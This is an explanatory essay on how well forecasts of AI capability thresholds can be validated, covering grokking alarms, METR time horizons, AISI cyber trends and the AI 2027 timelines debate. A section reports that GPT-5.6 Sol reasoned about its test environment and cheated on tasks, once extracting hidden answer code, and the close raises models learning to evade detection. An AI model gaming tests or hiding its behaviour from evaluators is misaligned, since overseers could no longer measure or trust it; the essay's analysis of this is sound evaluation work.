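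A more elaborate alarm combined several signals. On ordinary runs of the digit task, it gave 10,400 steps of warning, or 60% of the delay before grokking, with few false alarms. It also failed when experimenters controlled the norm, because doing so altered the signals it used to suppress false alarms. Howe did better with an alarm that combined a direct measure of what the network had learned with limits on the norm taken from earlier research. It still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the same change.

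Thresholds fitted to either domain failed in the other. In the arithmetic data, no alarm could keep false alarms to 5%, because some blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful ones showed before grokking. Another alarm seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but failed on new runs. It had mostly been detecting whether the experimenters had intervened in a run.

### How far to trust the result

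Howe's paper is a single-author preprint posted in July 2026, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication or detailed critique yet. Howe recorded the forecasts in a public code repository, where outsiders can inspect the order of the entries, but no independent registry held them. Howe also reports many failures, which makes selective reporting less likely. The positive result covers only one ability in two-layer models that learned artificial languages.

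Some of this probably holds for real language models. In published checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, Howe found that the previous-token head always appeared before copying. However, the checkpoints are far apart. In OLMo-2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and copying was not, but the next checkpoint Howe lists is at 21 billion, so the gap between them could be anything up to 20 billion tokens.

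*PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds for each of five model sizes. Howe overlooks it when arguing that public models can't test forecasts for individual seeds because developers release only one run for each configuration. The larger obstacle is the spacing of the checkpoints. In Howe's Pythia measurements, copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. If the seeds differed by the same proportion as in Howe's experiment, copying would appear in all of them within a span of only about 200 steps, which could fall entirely between two checkpoints.

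The Pythia results also roughly test Aoyama and colleagues' equation. Each Pythia update uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that batch size and sequence length, the equation predicts that induction heads begin to form at about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no sign of them at 1.07 billion. The equation can therefore be off by 30% or more, despite a correlation of 0.986 over a very wide range of training settings. That error is larger than the variation between Howe's seeds.

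The ratio of 1.19 may not hold for larger models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes and found that previous-token heads tend to form earlier in larger models. Aoyama and colleagues found that when induction heads form doesn't depend on model size. If both are right, previous-token heads form earlier relative to induction heads in larger models, and Howe's rule would forecast the ability too soon. Because Trott's checkpoints are coarse, this is only a reason to test the ratio at several sizes. Howe tested just one small increase in width.

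The validation was possible because the training runs took little compute to repeat. Howe trained 118 small language models on one consumer graphics card, and could freeze a rule one day and produce ten new outcomes to test it soon afterwards. Fusion scientists wait months for that many full-scale shots, and a developer may train a frontier model only once. The repeated runs also supplied the past errors needed for a conformal interval, and let Howe change one setting at a time until the rule failed.

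The blocked runs depended on knowing how the ability works. Howe could remove either the reason to copy or the layer that copying needs, so any alarm in those runs had to be false. Climate scientists looking for critical slowing down in the Atlantic have no comparable control that they know to be stable. Howe also used knowledge of the mechanism to devise the alarm and build the trap. Howe acknowledges that most of the abilities that worry AI developers have no known precursor, so no alarm of this kind can be tested for them yet.

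## How far can forecasts of frontier AI thresholds be validated?

Howe could test a forecast on ten new models, but a developer usually trains a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) only once and will probably change the training recipe for the next. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted their forecasts almost entirely to models that had improved through bigger and better initial training. They warned that OpenAI's o1, which spends more computation on reasoning before it answers, might start a new trend and make their forecasts too low.

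Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. With a simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues got Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. A forecast of 60% therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the scaffold.

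Unlike metal, a language model might behave differently because someone is testing it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. It also cheated so often that METR could not give a reliable figure for the model's ability.

### Eleven hours or 270?

METR measures ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Testers can then fit a falling curve such as

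$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a 50% horizon of four hours goes with an 80% horizon of one hour. As with detonators, testers need both successes and failures near h to locate it.

METR got three very different horizons from the same test, depending on how it treated the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

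| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit rose to more than five working years. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

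The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If the 50% horizon grows at the same rate, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 19 months of progress. The scoring rule therefore matters more than any plausible disagreement about the trend over the next year.

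METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is poor evidence against a sudden threshold, because crossing one would mean leaving the trend, though METR's reasoning is sound if progress is steady. Outsiders also can't check the scores, which OpenAI shared privately. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

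### The cyber trend that models outran

AISI uses the same kind of measure for hacking tasks, but requires success 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

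AISI had tested how much the 4.7-month figure depended on any single model by leaving out each one in turn. The figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single result determined the fit. This check cannot show whether the next model will follow the curve, and two in a row did not. AISI made the February estimate internally and writes that the fitted curve is "not a future prediction", so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. But anyone who had used either rate to plan defences would have had less time than expected.

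AISI also has too few long tasks to measure Mythos Preview's time horizon. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If these tasks are an independent sample of long hacking tasks, we can be 95% confident only that the model succeeds on at least 61% of such tasks. That isn't enough to establish an 80% horizon at that length, and repeating the same six tasks would not help much. Without any failures, the results also can't set an upper limit on the horizon.

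AISI could make the tasks harder by lowering the token limit, but the horizon would then describe a model under a tighter restriction than real attackers face. The present limit is already low, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated networks and thinks that even more would probably improve the results.

One model name can cover more than one system. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A forecaster who tracked only new model releases would have missed this change.

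### Forecasts with dates

Pimpale and colleagues published a frozen forecast in February 2025. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings by release date, then an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers had chosen this method from six candidates by fitting each to older models and comparing its predictions with newer models' scores. Its typical error in these tests was 9.5 percentage points. Some of the test periods covered only two months, and the researchers acknowledge that they had little evidence about longer ones.

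They forecast that the best scaffolds would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the actual figure at the end of 2025 was 81%. The 6-point miss is smaller than the typical hindcast error, and a forecast of no change from 62.2% would have missed by 19 points. The forecast curve reaches 81% roughly three or four months before it reaches 87%, so progress was a little behind the forecast.

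This is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, although the score was already high and rising. The companion forecast of 54% with the simple scaffold is harder to check, because someone would have to run that scaffold on the later models. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years may well reflect the real uncertainty, but almost any outcome would fall inside it.

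Human forecasters did about as well on SWE-bench Verified. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected a score of 88% by the end of the year. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two, so they weren't simply too optimistic about AI.

A wrong benchmark forecast may not be a reason to change a longer-term forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much after overshooting. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast benchmark progress and still have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

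Even an exact prediction about a public benchmark can be disputed. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, give the best actual score as 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1, and call progress "surprisingly slow". *Checking in on AI-2027*, a separate review, gives the same model 80% and calls the forecast "remarkably close", partly because another model reached 82% in September. The first score is 19% of the way from 72% to 85%, and the second is 62% of the way. Different scaffolds or amounts of computation probably explain the gap, and nobody had fixed a rule for measuring the outcome when the forecast was published.

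### A simulator of AI progress

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group behind AI 2027 saw a lack of good scenarios that try to follow what might happen from start to finish. The group supported its dates with a simulator that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply.

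The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in about 4.5 months, then calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set this threshold at 10 years of human work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. The method adds a few months for the system to become cheap and fast, then brings the date forward on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. The program repeats the calculation with many randomly drawn values to produce a distribution of dates.

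The important choice is how the doubling time changes. In 45% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, the time to complete n doublings is

$$t_n = T\left[1+(1-a)+\dots+(1-a)^{n-1}\right] = T\,\frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}$$

As n grows, this approaches T/a, so the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, that date is 40 months away. With a 5% reduction, it is 80 months away. The next table starts from a horizon of one hour and leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

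| Doublings | Time horizon | Months with a 10% reduction | Months with a 5% reduction | Months with no reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 10.8 | 11.4 | 12 |
| 6 | 64 hours | 18.7 | 21.2 | 24 |
| 10 | about 1,000 hours | 26.1 | 32.1 | 40 |
| 15 | about 33,000 hours | 31.8 | 42.9 | 60 |
| Unlimited | infinite | 40 | 80 | never |

After three doublings, the two accelerating curves differ by about half a month. At month 11, they predict horizons of 8.3 and 7.4 hours, which are 12% apart. METR estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. With errors of that size, a tester would need nearly 70 independent measurements at month 11 to favor one curve over the other at odds of 20 to 1.

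By month 24, the predictions are 415 and 124 hours, and one measurement with the same percentage error would usually be enough to tell them apart. But METR's longest tasks take people about a day, so its tests could not measure either horizon.

This comparison is too favourable, because it assumes the tester knows the first doubling time exactly. If the first doubling took 3.8 months and each later one took 5% less, the curve would complete its third doubling at 10.8 months, the same time as the curve with a 10% reduction, and the two would differ by no more than about six days at the earlier doublings. The curve with the 5% reduction would reach infinity at 76 months, and the other at 40.

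### The critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, found the same problem in the real data. An accelerating curve of the AI 2027 kind and another three-parameter curve fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but the first reached an infinite horizon before 2030, while the second predicted a horizon of a few months at that date. The published simulator nevertheless fixed the reduction at 10%, with no uncertainty.

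titotal drew six curves to show how little could be concluded from the data. Each is defensible if one accepts a reason for ignoring some of the data. The table gives the dates when the curves reach the two authors' thresholds.

| Assumption | 1.5-month threshold | 10-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's central values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
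| The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The whole trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Later results have weakened some of these stories. A threshold of 1.5 working months is about 250 hours at 80% reliability. In June 2026, METR's standard scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours even at 50% reliability, which is strong evidence against the first two rows. It doesn't rule out the last row, because that row's 10-hour ceiling is also for 80% reliability, where GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon would be shorter than 11.3 hours. The four remaining kinds of story range from a superhuman coder within a year or so to none at all.

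In another test, titotal ran the simulator backwards. With Jurkovic's central values, it implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI help, which would mean AI tools had been slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate for 2022 to 2024 was a speed-up of 3% to 30%.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), Lifland and his co-authors traced the bad backcast largely to a bug. The program interpolated the whole speed-up, from 1.1 today to 8.5 for a superhuman coder, which gives 3.06 halfway. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87. This was a failure of verification, since the code did not calculate what he intended. A comparison with the past would have exposed the bug, but the authors acknowledge that they had not tested how the horizon curve fitted the past before they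 published it.

After this and other corrections, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the mistakes titotal pointed out accounts for only nine months of that shift. The shift shows that the first distribution depended on errors as well as on beliefs about AI. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agree that many curves fit the data.

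They still defend accelerating growth, with two arguments that don't rely on the fit. The first is that an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of computation and research, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The second is that long tasks mostly require general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so learning to do year-long projects may help with two-year projects more than learning to do one-minute tasks helps with two-minute ones.

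The first argument seems sound if such a system is possible, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how large the reduction is. Lifland tried to estimate the size from his own experience of coding projects, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He concluded that the chosen curve probably accelerated too much at short horizons. Their newer model uses a median reduction of 8% per doubling instead of 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that change alone would increase the time to an infinite horizon from 45 months to 56.

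They have a better answer to another objection. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulator still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date. The authors reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the pace should depend on how capable AI already is. The rule is sensible, but the simulator did not enforce it.

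The second method was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. But titotal found that, in the code, each forecaster entered the date at which AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench. Lifland said that the fitted curve had informed these dates, but they differed considerably from the dates the curve gave. Someone who read only the description could easily have thought the final forecast used more data than it did.

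### Grading the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimate that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. This figure is an average across categories such as benchmarks and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

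The time-horizon score depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central simulator run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally showed readers, which contained an error. The graders also had to adjust for METR's updates to its tasks since the forecast.

The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research is even harder to grade, because the AI Futures Project has revised its estimate of the starting point. After the scenario was published, METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The project says its estimate of the speedup in early 2025 was therefore too high, and its estimate for late 2025 is now about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. The grade compares this revised estimate with the original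 forecast. The project thinks this may be unfairly harsh on the scenario, which was perhaps more wrong about the level of the speedup than about its rate of change.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the 65% figure to adjust the scenario's dates. If the same pace continued, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moves to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

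This adjustment corrects the speed of the scenario but keeps its shape. Suppose the forecast used the curve with a 10% reduction, but the true curve has a 5% reduction. After three doublings, a grader would find progress at 95% of the predicted pace and move the date of an infinite horizon from 40 months to 42, when the correct date would be 80. The authors expect that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be highly confident about whether the rapid rise will begin in 2027.

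Some forecasts will soon resolve. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027 and gives it a probability of about 6%. If powerful AI did not arrive by then, the result would favor the 6% forecast over a rival forecast of 50% by only 1.9 to 1, while its arrival would favor the rival by 8.3 to 1. Non-arrival would therefore be only weak evidence that the 6% forecast was better. Redwood Research credits Anthropic for making a prediction but wishes it had also made some that people could check sooner.

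AI models don't yet seem able to supply better forecasts. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on thousands of published scientific advances. The models were about as accurate as guessing when predicting whether an advance would happen. The dates they predicted were too late by an average of 5 to 36 months, depending on the model. The advances were mostly specific research results rather than AI capabilities, but predicting when something new will work is a similar task.

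### Acting before the forecast is reliable

Developers can respond to tests of their existing models without knowing when a dangerous ability will arrive. They name capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has High and Critical levels. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical level for AI self-improvement. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that OpenAI has raised its assessment of its models' biological capabilities to High, and that Anthropic has moved to ASL-3, the corresponding tier of its policy.

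A policy of this kind still requires a short forecast, because a developer may train the model further or give it better tools between tests, and somebody has to judge that it won't cross the threshold before the next one. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves without control. It later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found an incremental, on-trend improvement, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world.

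This is a sensible way to state a forecast because it limits the claim to a kind of change as well as a period of time, much like a validation domain defined by physical regime. But one confirmed case is weak support, and testers may disagree about whether a new training method is still incremental.

A safety buffer is the distance below a threshold at which a developer acts. Suppose, with an invented threshold, that extra safeguards must be in place before a model's 50% horizon reaches 200 hours, and that the developer tests every six months. With METR's standard scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of the interval is 3.5 times the estimate. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, it grows by a factor of 2.7 between tests. Allowing for both, the developer would have to act at a measured horizon of

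$$\frac{200}{3.5 \times 2.7} \approx 21 \text{ hours}$$

If the doubling time could fall to three months, the limit drops to 14 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below both limits at the estimate of 11.3 hours, but excluding the cheating attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours, far above both. The buffer has to cover the model's growth as well as errors in how testers prompt and score it, and the scoring may matter most.

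The 200-hour threshold in the calculation is also an assumption. Criticality analysts know where their threshold lies, but no experiment has shown at what time horizon an AI system could automate research or defeat a company's defences. AISI warns that its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well the measured abilities would work against defended systems. It recommends that organisations invest in basic security now, which is worthwhile under a wide range of growth rates.

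titotal and the authors of AI 2027 also favour plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, but they draw different lessons from this. titotal advises against basing major decisions on a simulator with so little empirical support. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that ignoring forecasts doesn't remove the need for one, since a student who enters law school is implicitly betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. That seems right, but a decision of this kind needs only a rough probability. It doesn't require anyone to believe the month in which a curve reaches infinity.

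Thresholds become harder to enforce if models learn to hide what they do. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Outside evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to distinguish evasion from a real improvement, and METR says that a traditional pre-release test cannot provide that access.
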